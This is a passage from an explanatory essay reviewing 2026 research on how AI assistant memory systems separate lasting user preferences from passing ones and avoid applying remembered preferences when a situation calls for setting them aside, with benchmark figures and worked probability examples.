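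Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, estimated a similar split for chatbot users. They used PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023 in which 1,396 people talked with 21 language models. At the start of each conversation, up to four models answered the same message, and the participant scored each answer. Chen and colleagues measured 12 features of the answers, such as their length and whether they included lists. They then estimated how much weight people gave each feature, with one part of the weight fixed for each person and another varying between that person's conversations.

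People generally gave longer answers higher scores. The average weight on length was 0.23, and the lasting part of the weight had a standard deviation of 0.17 across people. If these weights follow a normal distribution, about one person in eleven prefers shorter answers overall, other things being equal. Chen and colleagues also found lasting differences in how people responded to refusals, incoherent text, and answers dense with names and numbers. But for most of the 12 features, roughly half or more of the variation in weights was between conversations with the same person.

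This is the most direct estimate available for chatbots, and it is much less favourable to memory than the research on travel choices. However, each person's conversations also differed in subject, since some could be on any topic and others had to be about the participant's values or a controversial subject. Length mattered more to people when they had written a long message, and more in conversations about controversial subjects. An assistant can see both the message's length and its subject, so neither is a hidden feature. The data don't include the same person making the same request on different days, which we would need to estimate the effect of mood or hurry.

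The lasting part of people's tastes was also hard to learn. Participants had a median of six conversations. When Chen and colleagues estimated each person's weights separately from two halves of their conversations, the two sets of estimates had an average correlation of only 0.02. Their simulations produced similarly low correlations even with lasting differences built in, so the problem was too little data about each person. Personal information added at most 0.13 percentage points to the baseline accuracy of 65.8% in predicting which answer someone would score higher. A better model of people in general added 1.11 points.

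Participants' written remarks revealed more than their scores. Those who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave less weight to length in later ones. An assistant can therefore learn from a few explicit remarks about a lasting preference that it couldn't reliably infer from half a dozen sets of ratings.

### Judging the same thing twice

Asking people to repeat a judgement holds the request constant. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a small test in which ten people compared pairs of answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories, then did so again three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 comparisons (68%). Agreement was 74% when they had first called one answer much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better. Some disagreements may have been mild, because rating the answers "about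 the same" the second time also counted as disagreement.

We can work out roughly what 68% agreement means for an assistant that relies on lasting preferences. Suppose each person has a lasting favourite in every pair and chooses it with probability p each time. They make the same choice twice with probability

p² + (1 − p)²

This equals 0.68 when p is 0.8. An assistant that knew every lasting preference perfectly could therefore predict at most 80% of choices. The limit would be lower if people were more consistent about some pairs than others. In the extreme case, they would always choose the same answer in 36% of pairs and choose at random in the rest, so the assistant could predict only 68% of choices.

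All these figures are very uncertain because they come from only ten people and 75 comparisons. The true rate of agreement could easily be anywhere from 57% to 79%. Participants may also no longer have needed the answers by the time they judged them, so they may have cared less about the difference than they would have when they first asked.

Balepur, Hamada and colleagues (2026), in *DRACULA*, studied an assistant that writes reports on scientific papers. Before writing, it suggests actions such as adding a section on datasets, and the user selects the ones they want. Nineteen computer scientists used it over five weeks. Five months later, 18 of them selected actions again for four of their earlier questions, and the study recorded why they changed their minds.

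The agreement score gives equal weight to selected and rejected actions, with 1 for a perfect match and about 0.5 for random guessing. Participants' new selections, made five months later, matched their old ones with a score of 0.672. GPT-5 predicted the old selections about as well, scoring 0.664 when given each person's other past selections. In the main tests, GPT-5 scored 0.683 with the user's own past selections and 0.614 with examples from all users, which suggests that people had lasting preferences it could learn.

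Participants' consistency ranged from 0.434 to 0.945. GPT-5 did worse than the most consistent participants, so it had missed some of what their histories could reveal. For the least consistent, making better use of their histories might not have helped. One participant had first wanted a new interpretation of a problem but later wanted solutions. Another had asked for basic definitions to suit an audience, then left them out when reading the report alone. In both cases the question was the same, but the purpose of the report had changed.

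These examples are good evidence that hidden, passing goals can change which response is best, but how often they do so may differ in ordinary use. Participants had picked their questions from a list of other people's, so their goals may have been less definite than those of someone who needed an answer for their own work. Interests and expertise can also drift over five months.

Even moral judgements vary over a few days. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people to choose which of two imaginary patients should receive a kidney. They analysed the answers of 404 people who completed three to five sessions over up to two weeks. Six of the choices appeared twice in every session, with the details in a different order each time. Depending on the choice, people departed from their usual answer about 6% to 20% of the time on average, and more often when the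 considerations for and against each patient were closely balanced.

Some participants seemed to simplify how they made decisions over the sessions, while others varied in no clear direction. Keswani and colleagues argue that an AI system should follow a considered change of mind but ignore the effects of tiredness or inattention. A record of choices alone may not distinguish the two.

People's general descriptions of what they want are much more stable. *PRISM-X* (2026) followed up with 530 of the PRISM participants after about 22 months and showed them what they had written about how an AI model should behave. Of these, 488 (92%) agreed that it still represented their preferences. This figure probably overstates the stability of their views, because agreeing with an old answer is easier than producing the same answer again. But even if it is accurate, it is compatible with 68% agreement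 about particular answers. Someone may always want responses to be accurate and concise, but trade one against the other differently when they have a deadline.

*Elicitive User Interfaces* (2026) gives a small example of both patterns in the same people. Three participants used a system that involved them in designing interfaces for their own tasks, over six or seven sessions each. Several of their preferences about how the system should consult them had settled by the second session. But two participants changed their preference about how rough or finished a sketch should be as late as the fifth and seventh sessions, because it depended on what the sketch represented.

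We need to know how much people's changes of mind matter, as well as how often they happen. In the kidney study, people were least consistent about the choices they found hardest, and in the chatbot study they were less consistent about slight preferences than strong ones. If most changes happen when two responses are almost equally good, ignoring them will do little harm. Ruth's case is different, because the wrong answer matters a lot to her when she is in a hurry. The chatbot study suggests that strong preferences can change too. In 12 of the 46 comparisons where people had called one answer much better, they no longer preferred it three days later.

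## How a memory system tells a lasting trait from a passing remark

Suppose a new user asks an assistant to shorten its first answer. The user may like short answers in general, or may just be busy today. The request looks the same either way, and the memory system has to decide whether to record it as a lasting preference.

Suppose 20% of users want brevity as a rule and ask for it on 90% of occasions, while the other 80% ask for it on 10% of occasions, when they are in a hurry. Out of 100 new users, we should expect 26 to ask for brevity the first time, 18 because they want it as a rule and 8 because they are in a hurry. After one request, the probability that a user has a standing preference for brevity is therefore 18/26, or 69%.

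| What the assistant has observed | Chance of a standing preference |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 20% |
| One request for brevity | 69% |
| Requests on two occasions | 95% |
| A request, then an occasion without one | 20% |

The method is the same as for Ruth's liking for explanations, except that the odds start at 1 to 4 and each occasion multiplies or divides them by nine. One quiet evening therefore cancels one request. A system that saves notes only about what users say would record the request but not the quiet evening, so its estimate would stay at 69%.

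The calculation also assumes that the occasions are independent. A user rushing to meet a deadline might ask for brevity five times in one evening. Counting these requests as five occasions would put the chance of a standing preference above 99.9%. But if anyone who asks once in an evening tends to keep asking, the five requests should count as one, and the chance is still 69%.

The calculation also allows for only two kinds of user, so it can't represent a preference that depends on context. Someone who wants brevity at work and explanations at home might ask for brevity on every other occasion. The estimate would then alternate between 69% and 20% for as long as the pattern continued.

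### Letting evidence fade at two speeds

A memory system can avoid classifying each remark by recording every remark twice, in a store that fades quickly and a store that lasts. In *User Preference Modeling for Conversational LLM Agents*, Hao, Mehri and colleagues (2026) represent each user by two vectors (lists of 256 numbers), one short-term and one long-term.

A small language model first reads the recent conversation and writes preference cards. Each card pairs a condition with an action, such as showing every step when solving algebra. The software gives each card a vector of its own, so that cards on similar subjects have similar vectors. When the user sends a request, a search finds cards that might apply, and the software scores each one:

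score = relevance to the request + (b · L + c · S) · v

Here v is the card's vector, L and S are the user's long-term and short-term vectors, and b and c set how much L and S count. The last term is larger when the user's vectors point in the same direction as the card's. The system adds the highest-scoring cards to the assistant's instructions.

The software then checks the user's next message for signs of satisfaction. Words like "thanks" count in favour of the cards it chose, and words like "redo" count against them. From this it calculates an adjustment, g, which points towards those cards if the reaction was better than usual for this user and away from them if it was worse. Both vectors change:

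L ← L + p · g

S ← (1 − d) · S + q · g

The numbers p and q control the size of each step, and d is the share of the short-term vector that fades at every turn. When the session ends, S goes back to zero, while L carries over to the next session.

Each reaction moves the long-term and short-term vectors in the same direction. If Ruth rejects a long explanation on a rushed Thursday, her long-term vector also shifts towards brevity, though it should shift back over many calmer evenings. Koren's daily adjustments protected the estimate of lasting taste from such shifts more directly.

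Hao and colleagues tested the system on 60 simulated users with 60 maths and coding sessions each, using the same simulation as Mehri and colleagues' study of long-term collaboration:

| Assistant | Problems solved | Sessions that ran out of turns |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 54.3% | 29.2% |
| Written summary after each session | 54.4% | 28.8% |
| Preference cards, no user vectors | 52.0% | 44.3% |
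| Preference cards and both vectors | 55.2% | 26.4% |

The vectors helped mainly by undoing the harm the cards did when used alone. As cards accumulated, the search retrieved more irrelevant ones, and the assistant became hesitant and unfocused. Compared with written summaries, the full system saved users some effort but did not solve significantly more problems.

In a smaller test, the assistant solved 74.0% of hard maths problems with both vectors and 70.0% with neither. With either vector alone, its score fell in between. But each version had only 150 sessions, so the gap between 74.0% and 70.0% is just six problems.

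More importantly, the simulated users again had no passing wishes for the short-term vector to detect, although that vector may have helped the assistant notice which standing preferences mattered for the current problem. The long-term vectors were also only weakly related to what users wanted. Across pairs of users, the correlation between similarity in preferences and similarity in vectors was 0.04. The design is sensible, but this experiment can't show that it separates lasting wishes from passing ones.

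### Sorting remarks by what they say

Other systems ask a language model to judge from the content of a remark how long it will stay true. TAME, the assistant in *TAMEing Long Contexts in Personalization*, does this for the people, pets and objects in a user's life. After each exchange, the model can add, change or remove entries in a *dynamic memory*. If it judges that an entry describes something stable, it moves the entry to a *static memory*. The dynamic memory holds ten entries, and when it overflows, the software discards the oldest short-term ones.

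To answer a question about a photo, the software identifies who or what is in the picture and searches both memories. The model then selects the relevant entries and writes its answer. In one example, a hamster called Pip loves cardboard tubes and has just chewed his favourite to pieces. The user wants a cheap replacement, so a good answer needs both the lasting fact and the recent one.

TAME correctly answered 56.7% of 180 questions that required both long-term and short-term facts, compared with 38.3% for the best rival system. A language model classified each fact as long-term or short-term before writing the conversations and questions. The test is therefore good evidence that storing the two kinds separately helps in clear cases, but it doesn't cover remarks that could be either.

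Discarding the oldest entries first is also crude, because how long an entry lasts then depends on how much the user writes. The system could lose a note about a pet's broken leg after one afternoon of heavy use, yet keep a note about a cold for weeks if the user seldom wrote.

OpenAI's *Context Engineering for Personalization*, a guide for developers, relies more on the user's own wording. It builds a travel assistant that starts each session with a profile and a list of lasting notes. During the conversation, the assistant saves anything useful as a session note, which overrides a lasting note if they conflict. When the session ends, a language model merges the session notes into the lasting ones. It is instructed to drop anything that applies only to the current trip, and is given a list of phrases that signal this, such as "this time" and "tonight". The software then clears the session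 notes.

In the guide's example, a user who normally likes aisle seats says that they are vegetarian, and later says, "This time, I like to have a window seat." The merged list correctly gains a note about vegetarian meals and keeps the one about aisle seats.

The user's words "this time" made it easy to tell that the request for a window seat was temporary. If the user had asked only for a window seat, the model would have had much less evidence of that. It could reasonably have replaced the aisle preference, despite years of aisle seats, because its instructions were to resolve conflicts in favour of the most recent note.

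Even in the successful example, the merge changed the note from "usually prefers aisle seats" to "Prefers aisle seats", removing the hint that there could be exceptions. OpenAI calls merging the most error-prone stage and recommends testing it, but its guide includes no measurements of how often it goes wrong.

### Deciding whether a whole session is worth keeping

Whether a conversation is worth storing can also depend on what a person generally uses the assistant for. *Personalize-then-Store* (Kim et al., 2026) gives the example of two users, Alice and Bob. Alice is working on her cooking over many months and occasionally asks about travel. Bob is planning his honeymoon and occasionally wants a recipe. A conversation about recipes is worth storing for Alice but not for Bob, even if the two conversations are nearly identical.

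One system skips a session if it seems to be a one-off and otherwise passes it to an ordinary memory system. Researchers compared three ways for a language model to make this decision. The model could read only the current session, read it alongside short summaries of recent sessions, or keep a running list of the user's projects and assign sessions to them. With a running list, the model can also reclassify an old session, for example when an isolated question turns out to have been the start of a project.

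| What the model used | Model | Needed sessions it skipped | One-off sessions it stored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current session only | Qwen3-14B | 46% | 12% |
| Current session only | GPT-5 mini | 30% | 26% |
| Recent summaries as well | Qwen3-14B | 72% | 1% |
| Recent summaries as well | GPT-5 mini | 29% | 21% |
| Running list of projects | Qwen3-14B | 12% | 28% |
| Running list of projects | GPT-5 mini | 2% | 65% |

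None of the methods did well at both storing the sessions that would be needed and skipping the rest. GPT-5 mini with a list of projects almost never skipped a needed session, but this was partly because it also stored two-thirds of the unneeded ones.

When In and colleagues gave the system the correct labels, it kept considerably more of the important facts and answered more questions correctly. The benefit shrank as the memory limit rose from 100 entries to 500. Most of it disappeared when the system relied on the models' own decisions instead. The list of projects was only slightly better than storing every session, and the other two methods were worse.

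The list also adapted poorly to change. When a user finished a project and went back to asking occasional questions on the same subject, the model kept assigning those questions to the old project. A model that evaluated each session separately didn't have this problem.

These results come from 20 synthetic users, which In and colleagues built in a way that favours skipping one-off sessions. The tests never asked about anything in those sessions, so skipping them did no harm. A real user might mention being vegetarian only once, in a question about restaurants.

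Deciding whether to store whole sessions wouldn't help with Ruth's deadline, either. Her spreadsheet questions form one long project, so the system would store Thursday's session, including her wish for a bare formula, along with the others.

### Interests that fade or expire

Some preferences last long enough to seem permanent but later end. *PersonaMem-v3*, a benchmark from August 2026, includes an analysis of 1,554 preference trajectories, each following one user's interest in one category over a month of social media activity. In 77% of them, the user kept returning to the category. Interest faded in 13%, grew into something new in 8%, and appeared as a short burst in 1%.

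Bursts of activity are the hardest to interpret. If someone suddenly looks at dozens of posts about Japan, they may be planning a holiday, reacting to a news story, or starting to learn the language. More of the same activity wouldn't show which explanation is right, but what the person does in later weeks might.

These percentages don't measure how common passing interests are. The analysis covers only sustained trajectories, which leaves out many brief ones, and a month is too short to show whether an interest will last a year. To protect privacy, the dataset also builds each "user" from the pooled activity of about ten people with similar interests, so an apparent new interest may partly reflect a different person's activity.

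The benchmark used a point system to identify real preferences. Each deliberate action that supported a preference, such as saving a post, earned one point, and each indirect sign, such as lingering on a post, earned half a point. A lasting preference needed 20 points if the evidence was deliberate and 50 if it was indirect, while a short-term interest needed only 3. The designers chose these values to suit their data, which has over 4,000 events per user. If Ruth made the same request to an assistant once every evening, it would take almost three weeks to reach 20 points.

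The benchmark also tests whether models stop using a preference after it expires. Even with the same model, results depended heavily on the form of memory. GPT-5.5 relied on the expired preference in 25.7% of cases when it had a written profile it had updated over time. With Mem0, a memory system that retrieves separate dated facts, the figure was 51.4%. Agents that searched the original records relied on the expired preference in 37% to 40% of cases. In typical failures, the model built its answer around a cruise the user was no longer planning or a car they no longer needed to ship.

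Mem0 searches by topic, so it can retrieve notes that no longer apply. The test cases all involve an expired preference, so the percentages don't measure how often this happens in everyday use.

Ordinary accuracy scores can miss this kind of mistake, because an answer may contain everything it should and some outdated information as well. Uddin, Shubham and colleagues (2026), in *From Recall to Forgetting*, propose a score that subtracts a penalty:

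score = share of current facts included − w · share of outdated facts used

The weight w is the fraction of facts on the question's checklist that are outdated, and the score can't go below zero. If a checklist has three current facts and two outdated ones, w is 0.4. An answer that includes all three current facts and one of the two outdated ones scores 1 − 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.8. Scored on recall alone, it would get full marks.

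Uddin and colleagues used this score to test four language models and six memory systems on conversations from ten simulated people. The models often reused information that was no longer valid, and adding a memory system helped only slightly.

### Mistakes in everyday use

Users of commercial assistants have described similar problems. Hindustan Times' *Your Chatbot Has a Long Memory. That Isn't Always a Good Thing* describes how Brian Del Rosario, a software engineer in Utah, told his chatbot that he and his wife had separated so that it would leave her out of a future trip. It then kept bringing up the divorce. When he asked for help with his schedule, it suggested that the divorce was stretching him thin, and when he complained about a bad day at work, it blamed the divorce.

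Del Rosario's divorce was a lasting fact, and the chatbot was right to remember it when planning trips. Its mistake was using the divorce, which Del Rosario had mentioned for one purpose, to explain everything else. A system that only sorts facts into lasting and passing can't prevent this, because a fact can be misused while it is still true.

Woodward's hypothetical case of hundreds of golf-course photographs shows a weakness in counting evidence. That many photos would pass almost any threshold for a lasting interest, so the system would correctly identify a stable pattern but misinterpret it. In a similar example from Venkatachary, Gemini finds a receipt for heavy metal tickets and starts suggesting concerts, although the user bought the tickets as a present for a brother.

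Assistants can also lose facts they should have kept. In another of Venkatachary's examples, a user tells Gemini, "I don't usually eat steak," and a week later it recommends a steakhouse.

Del Rosario's account of one person's experience and Google's examples of known weaknesses show that memory can fail in both directions, but not how often it does.

### Which mistake costs more

A memory system can mistake a passing state for a lasting trait and store it, or fail to recognize a lasting trait and discard it. Reducing one kind of mistake usually increases the other, so the right threshold for storage depends on how much harm each mistake does.

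Let p be the chance that a wish is lasting. Storing a wish that turns out to be passing costs F, and discarding one that turns out to be lasting costs M. On average, storing costs (1 − p) · F and discarding costs p · M. The system should therefore store the wish when

p > F / (F + M)

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. In the brevity example, the system should then store the preference after a single request, because that request makes the preference 69% likely.

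But a false note often does more harm than a missed preference because its effects last longer. Someone who gets short answers because of a false note may put up with ten of them before working out why, while a user whose preference the system missed can ask again next time. If F is therefore ten times M, the threshold rises to 91%, and the system should wait for a request on a second occasion, which raises the chance that the preference is lasting to 95%.

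For some facts, failing to store a lasting trait does more harm than storing a passing remark. Suppose a user mentions once that a recipe can't contain nuts. They may have an allergy, or they may be cooking for a guest who does. Wrongly recording an allergy would rule out a few good recipes, while failing to record a real one could put the user in hospital. If the second mistake is 99 times as bad as the first, the system should store the note whenever the chance that the user has an allergy is above 1%.

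The harm from storing too much also depends on how the system uses its notes. Hao and colleagues deliberately set their card-writing model to extract preferences liberally. It found 97.5% of the preferences in a test set, but only 37.7% of what it extracted was correct. The errors did little harm when the user vectors helped choose among the cards. Without the vectors, they probably contributed to the large number of sessions that ran out of turns.

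More space lets a memory system keep more facts but doesn't guarantee better answers. In *PersonaMem-v3*, raising the size limit on GPT-5.5's written profile from 2,048 tokens (roughly, word fragments) to 8,192 increased the share of recorded facts that were still there at the end from 63% to 91%, but overall accuracy changed only modestly.

A system can keep a tentative note of a request until it has enough evidence to tell whether the preference is lasting. OpenAI's guide suggests attaching confidence scores or expiry dates to notes about changeable preferences. However, its example code clears every session note after the merge, so any request that the model doesn't promote is lost. If the user repeats the request a week later, the system treats it as the first, and the estimated chance of a lasting preference is 69% again instead of 95%. With a threshold of 91%, such a system would never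 learn the preference, however many times the user asked. A tentative note that counted the occasions with and without a request would solve this, and it wouldn't have to affect any answers until the chance passed the threshold.

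## Whether assistants set a remembered preference aside when the situation calls for it

*Over-application* means using a remembered preference when the situation calls for setting it aside. Suppose Ruth mentions her deadline in Thursday's message, but the assistant still follows its note that she likes explanations and sends a page on lookup functions. More history wouldn't have helped, because the deadline was already in her message.

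Several research groups ran tests in 2026 and found that assistants often fail to act on a deadline they can see, which we have so far assumed they would do. Acting on a visible deadline is easier than guessing from terse wording that the user is in a hurry.

### The same request in two situations

*PairPref*, published in September 2026, uses 1,227 pairs of situations. The two situations in each pair have the same user preference and request and differ only in their circumstances, so that the preference should guide the answer in just one of them. In one pair, the user wants food hot enough to numb the mouth and asks, "What should I order?" In the first situation, nobody else is eating from the user's bowl. In the second, the person sharing it has been hiccuping after trying the table sauce, so a very hot dish no longer suits everyone eating it.

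The change in situation is time pressure in 136 pairs, the user's physical state in 191, and the user's emotional state in 72. The others involve changes such as who is present, how much money is available, or whom the user is choosing for. The model does not have to search for anything, because it receives the preference in a list of 16 stored notes, followed by a message describing the situation, up to five filler exchanges, and the request.

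Eight models took the test in two forms. In the first, they chose from four ready-made replies. One reply followed the preference, two set it aside, and one answered a different question. In the second, they wrote their own answers, and another model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, judged whether each answer relied on the preference and whether it suited the situation. A model succeeds on a pair of situations only if it handles both correctly.

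| Model | Chose suitable replies in both situations | Wrote suitable answers in both | Used the preference in both written answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.4% | 9.3% | 88.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 59.5% | 10.6% | 83.6% |
| GLM-5.3 | 58.4% | 5.7% | 90.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 57.9% | 17.9% | 71.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 57.9% | 18.3% | 75.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 55.2% | 13.5% | 81.3% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 54.1% | 12.7% | 81.2% |
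| Grok 4.6 | 23.6% | 3.6% | 92.0% |

Models usually failed the writing test by using the preference in both situations, even in pairs where they had chosen the right replies. Among the pairs where Claude Opus 5's written answers were scored, it chose suitable replies for both situations in 719. In 641 of those, it used the preference in both written answers.

In one example, the user insists on coffee that is poured by hand and made with beans from a single origin, and wants advice on what to buy at a market stall. When the user's prepaid wristband had plenty of credit, Claude Opus 5 recommended a pour-over. When the credit covered only the self-serve urn, it chose the ready-made reply recommending the house drip coffee. But when it wrote its own answer, it began with "Skip the urn" and suggested buying food instead, then walking to another shop for coffee. The judge marked the written answer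 as a failure. That is debatable, because someone so particular might prefer no coffee to urn coffee, although the credit might not have covered the food either.

The researchers also removed parts of the input to see what the models relied on. Without the situation, the models they tested chose the reply that followed the preference in 83% to 90% of cases, with almost no difference between the two sides of a pair. This shows that the models did use the situation. When the researchers removed the stored notes instead, more than half of the original difference remained. A model can reject a reply about very hot food because it doesn't suit the company, without weighing a remembered preference. The scores for choosing may therefore overstate how well models judge when to use memory.

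A stricter prompt, which explained that a preference can be true without being applicable, had mixed effects. Claude Opus 5 wrongly chose the preference less often (down from 11.5% to 3.6%), but it also chose it less often when that was the right choice (down from 76.4% to 67.6%). In the writing test, GPT-6 Astra's success rate rose from 17.9% to 26.8%, and GLM-5.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash improved by a few percentage points, while Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro did slightly worse.

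### Limits of the test

*PairPref* counts a written answer for the unsuitable situation as a failure if it relies on the preference at all, even implicitly. In the restaurant example, a mild dish with chilli oil on the side might please both people, but a judge could count the chilli oil as use of the preference. Some of the failures behind the low success rates are therefore probably answers that users would have liked.

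The test also excludes pairs in which either answer offers two alternatives without choosing one, such as one dish for eating alone and another for company. This can be a good answer when the assistant is unsure. Excluding these pairs and those with invalid outputs removed between 6% and 18% of each model's pairs. Even if we counted all the excluded pairs as successes, no model would succeed in more than about 30% of pairs.

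No person checked the judge's verdicts on the written answers, but the judge's mistakes are unlikely to explain the main result. For the six models tested both with and without stored notes, the judge's average score for use of the preference in unsuitable situations was between 65 and 84 out of 100 with the notes and between 8 and 16 without them.

A language model wrote the situations, and it isn't clear how many of them people would accept. Two annotators reviewed 200 pairs and both agreed with the intended labels in 180. But the researchers had revised situations in 107 of those pairs before the review, and the models were tested on the original wording. Newer versions of several of the models have since come out. The results are strong evidence that over-application was common in these models, but weak evidence of how often users encounter it.

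### Personal style in formal letters

*BenchPreS* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tests a more obvious conflict between preference and situation. The researchers gave models the profiles of 10 invented users, each with about 150 stored facts and five style preferences, such as a humorous tone, emojis or a nickname. The models then wrote on the user's behalf in 39 formal settings, for example to a tax official about a discrepancy or to a bank about a loan. Three annotators judged which preferences suited each setting, and the researchers kept only the cases where all three agreed.

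Yoon and colleagues use two measures. The *misapplication rate* is the share of unsuitable preferences that the model applies anyway, and the *appropriate application rate* is the share of suitable ones that it applies. A model that ignores memory scores 0% on both, and one that follows every preference scores 100% on both, so only the two measures together show whether a model is selective. Four of the ten models also took the test with a prompt telling them to include suitable preferences and leave out unsuitable ones:

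| Model | Misapplication, ordinary prompt | Misapplication, selective prompt | Appropriate application, ordinary prompt | Appropriate application, selective prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86% | 13% | 89% | 85% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 61% | 41% | 88% | 85% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53% | 14% | 88% | 85% |
| GPT-5.2 | 41% | 22% | 87% | 87% |

With the ordinary prompt, one model wrote to a screening company that a user's rental history was as empty as a salad bar at a doughnut convention. All ten models could list every preference when asked, so forgetting didn't cause such mistakes. In the two model families that Yoon and colleagues compared, turning on step-by-step reasoning made the models apply preferences more often, both where they fit and where they didn't, without making the models more selective.

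The selective prompt helped much more here than the stricter prompt did in *PairPref*. A likely reason is that the conventions of formal letters are well known and the request names the recipient. In *PairPref*, the model has to work out what a remark about a hiccuping companion implies for the order. Ruth's deadline falls between these cases, since she states it in her request but no convention sets how long an answer should be when a budget is due.

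### Recognising that a preference doesn't apply

People find many of these judgements easy. In *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?*, Feng, Gan and colleagues (2026) asked people and models whether a preference should be ignored, used to support an answer or allowed to dominate it. For example, a user who likes music with a strong rhythm might ask for something to fall asleep to. When the right answer was to ignore the preference, people were correct 86% of the time, while the four models scored between 6% and 38%.

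Feng and colleagues conclude from thin evidence that more capable models are worse at ignoring preferences. GPT-5 scored 12%, below DeepSeek-V3's 38%, but the smallest of the four models, Qwen2.5-7B, scored lowest.

More recent work suggests that models can recognise an unsuitable preference but still use it when they write an answer. *Over-Personalization Is a Decision Failure* (Jang, Jun and Lee, 2026) tested four open-weight models on the cases from BenchPreS and from Feng and colleagues. Gemma-4-31B rejected 99% of the unsuitable preferences in BenchPreS when it only had to label each preference. But when it wrote answers to the same cases, a judge scored them 9.4 out of 10 for how much of the unsuitable preferences they contained.

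The information was still present inside the models as they prepared to answer. Jang and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the models' internal activity and found that these could usually tell suitable preferences from unsuitable ones. They then measured each model's inclination to use a preference with a score:

s = log P(apply) − log P(set aside)

Telling a model that it would have to write an answer after labelling the preferences raised this score on every set of cases, even before the model had started the answer. The average rise was between 0.3 and 5.2, depending on the model and the cases. For Ministral-3-8B on the BenchPreS cases it was about 3, which multiplies the odds of applying a preference by e³, or about 20. This would raise a 10% probability of applying a preference to about 69%. Suitable preferences still tended to score higher than unsuitable ones, so the models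 could distinguish them about as well as before, but they were much more likely to apply any given preference.

Some of this effect comes from the wording of the instruction, which asked for a personalized response. With a shorter instruction that didn't mention applying or suppressing preferences, the average rise for Ministral-3-14B was 0.9 instead of 1.5. Telling a model that it would have to write a fixed phrase afterwards had little effect or lowered the score.

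These findings could explain why models in *PairPref* chose suitable replies but wrote unsuitable answers. But the largest model Jang and colleagues tested had 31 billion parameters, so the same mechanism may not operate in the leading commercial models.

### Why more memory can make over-application worse

*OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) compared models with and without memory on 1,700 questions. Some test whether a model brings up the user's past needlessly, as when a user who often talks about cooking asks how HTTP differs from HTTPS. Others test whether it agrees with the user too readily, or gives nearly the same answer to different questions. Memory lowered overall scores by 26% to 61%, depending on the model and the memory system. A model without memory has an advantage on such a test, and about half of the questions measured how repetitive the answers were. But scores also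 fell sharply on questions unrelated to the user's interests. On these, GPT-4o-mini scored 99.9 out of 100 without memory, 78 with a simple search of past conversations, and 38 with MemU, a more elaborate system that summarises them.

Hu and colleagues identify two causes. Memory systems returned notes even when none was relevant, and the models then gave the notes more than twice as much attention as the user's question, after adjusting for length. Better recall didn't prevent this. The memory system MEMOS answered 78% of questions about past conversations correctly, against 49% for simple search, but it was worse at leaving past conversations out of unrelated answers.

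The more notes an assistant stores, the more a search can return by mistake. If each unneeded note had a 10% chance of affecting an answer, independently of the others, five such notes would affect 41% of answers and twenty would affect 88%. In practice, the number of notes may matter less than this suggests. When *PairPref* cut the list from 16 notes to the preference and its four closest companions, the models did not choose the right reply any more consistently; one preference that seemed to apply was enough to cause the problem.

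A longer history can also do harm by making a preference look more certain. An assistant that applies preferences more readily when it is confident in them will become less likely to accept Ruth's exceptions as it learns more about her. Nobody has tested this directly, but summarising could make it more likely by removing qualifiers, as when OpenAI's example system dropped "usually" from its note about aisle seats.

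### Remedies and what they cost

Filtering out notes before the model receives them reduces over-application but can also remove useful notes. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured both effects. The median failure rate of 18 models was 53% on questions where facts from one area of the user's life could intrude on another. This figure is high partly because the researchers selected cases that provoked failures and counted a case as failed if any of three replies was bad. Under that rule, the failure rate could be 53% with as few as 22% of individual replies being bad.

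The strictest filter kept only notes that were very similar in meaning to the request. It cut the average rate of intrusions from 50% to 0%, but the models then failed to make full use of helpful notes in 97% of cases, up from 20%. Both effects were smaller when a language model selected the notes, with intrusions falling to 31% and failures to use helpful notes rising from 19% to 27%. Similarity is a poor guide because a preference can closely match the request and still not apply, as with Ruth's liking for explanations on Thursday.

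Some models are good at both ignoring unrelated facts and using helpful ones, even without a filter. Unrelated facts affected Claude Opus 4.5's answers in 18% of cases, and it failed to make full use of helpful ones in only 2%. GPT-4o's figures were 13% and 53%. Pulipaka and colleagues point out that the two abilities are only weakly related, so developers don't necessarily have to give up one for the other.

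Another remedy is to decide which preferences apply before asking for an answer. Jang and colleagues had the model label each preference as suitable or not in a separate call, then gave it the labels when it wrote the answer. On BenchPreS, this reduced Gemma-4-31B's score for including unsuitable preferences from 9.4 to 1.1, close to the minimum of 1, and left its use of suitable ones almost unchanged. On the everyday requests from Feng and colleagues, the score fell only from 8.3 to 5.2. The separate call also adds some delay and expense to every answer.

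Feng and colleagues instead compare the user's actual words with what the user would probably have written if they had wanted the preference used. For example, someone who wanted lively music at bedtime would probably have said so. The method handled every preference correctly in 73% of a set of failures collected from a commercial assistant, only 25 percentage points more than an ordinary prompt, which succeeded in 48% of the same cases. The method would not help Ruth on an evening when she types her usual four words.

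*EvoMemState* (Xiang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) separates whether a fact is still valid from whether it applies to a given request. As facts arrive, the system records which ones replace, limit or contradict others, which helps with expired preferences. When a request arrives, a small language model describes which facts apply, what role each should play and which should take priority. For Ruth's Thursday message, the record would mark her preference for explanations as current, and the description should give her deadline priority.

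The researchers trained the small model by trial and error. Another model answered each question with and without the description, and the reward was the difference between the two scores. On MemSyco-Bench, a test of when and how to use memories, the full system scored 57.6% with Qwen3-8B writing the answers, while the best of nine rivals scored 45.4%. The score was 49.6% without the description and 49.7% with a description from the small model before training. So telling the small model to think about which facts apply barely helped here until it had been trained.

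### Missing information and unused information

In most of these tests the model has all the information it needs, so they can't show how much of an assistant's total error comes from missing information. Xiang and colleagues come closest to separating those errors from errors in using the information. On questions that required several related memories, three of the five existing systems they studied failed to retrieve everything relevant about 60% of the time. Even when the systems retrieved everything, only 50.5% of their answers were right on average, and a prompt to reconsider the memories lowered this to 48.9%. Both sources of error were therefore large, but a better search could have found the missing facts in the user's history, whereas no search of that history could find a deadline that Ruth hasn't mentioned to anyone.

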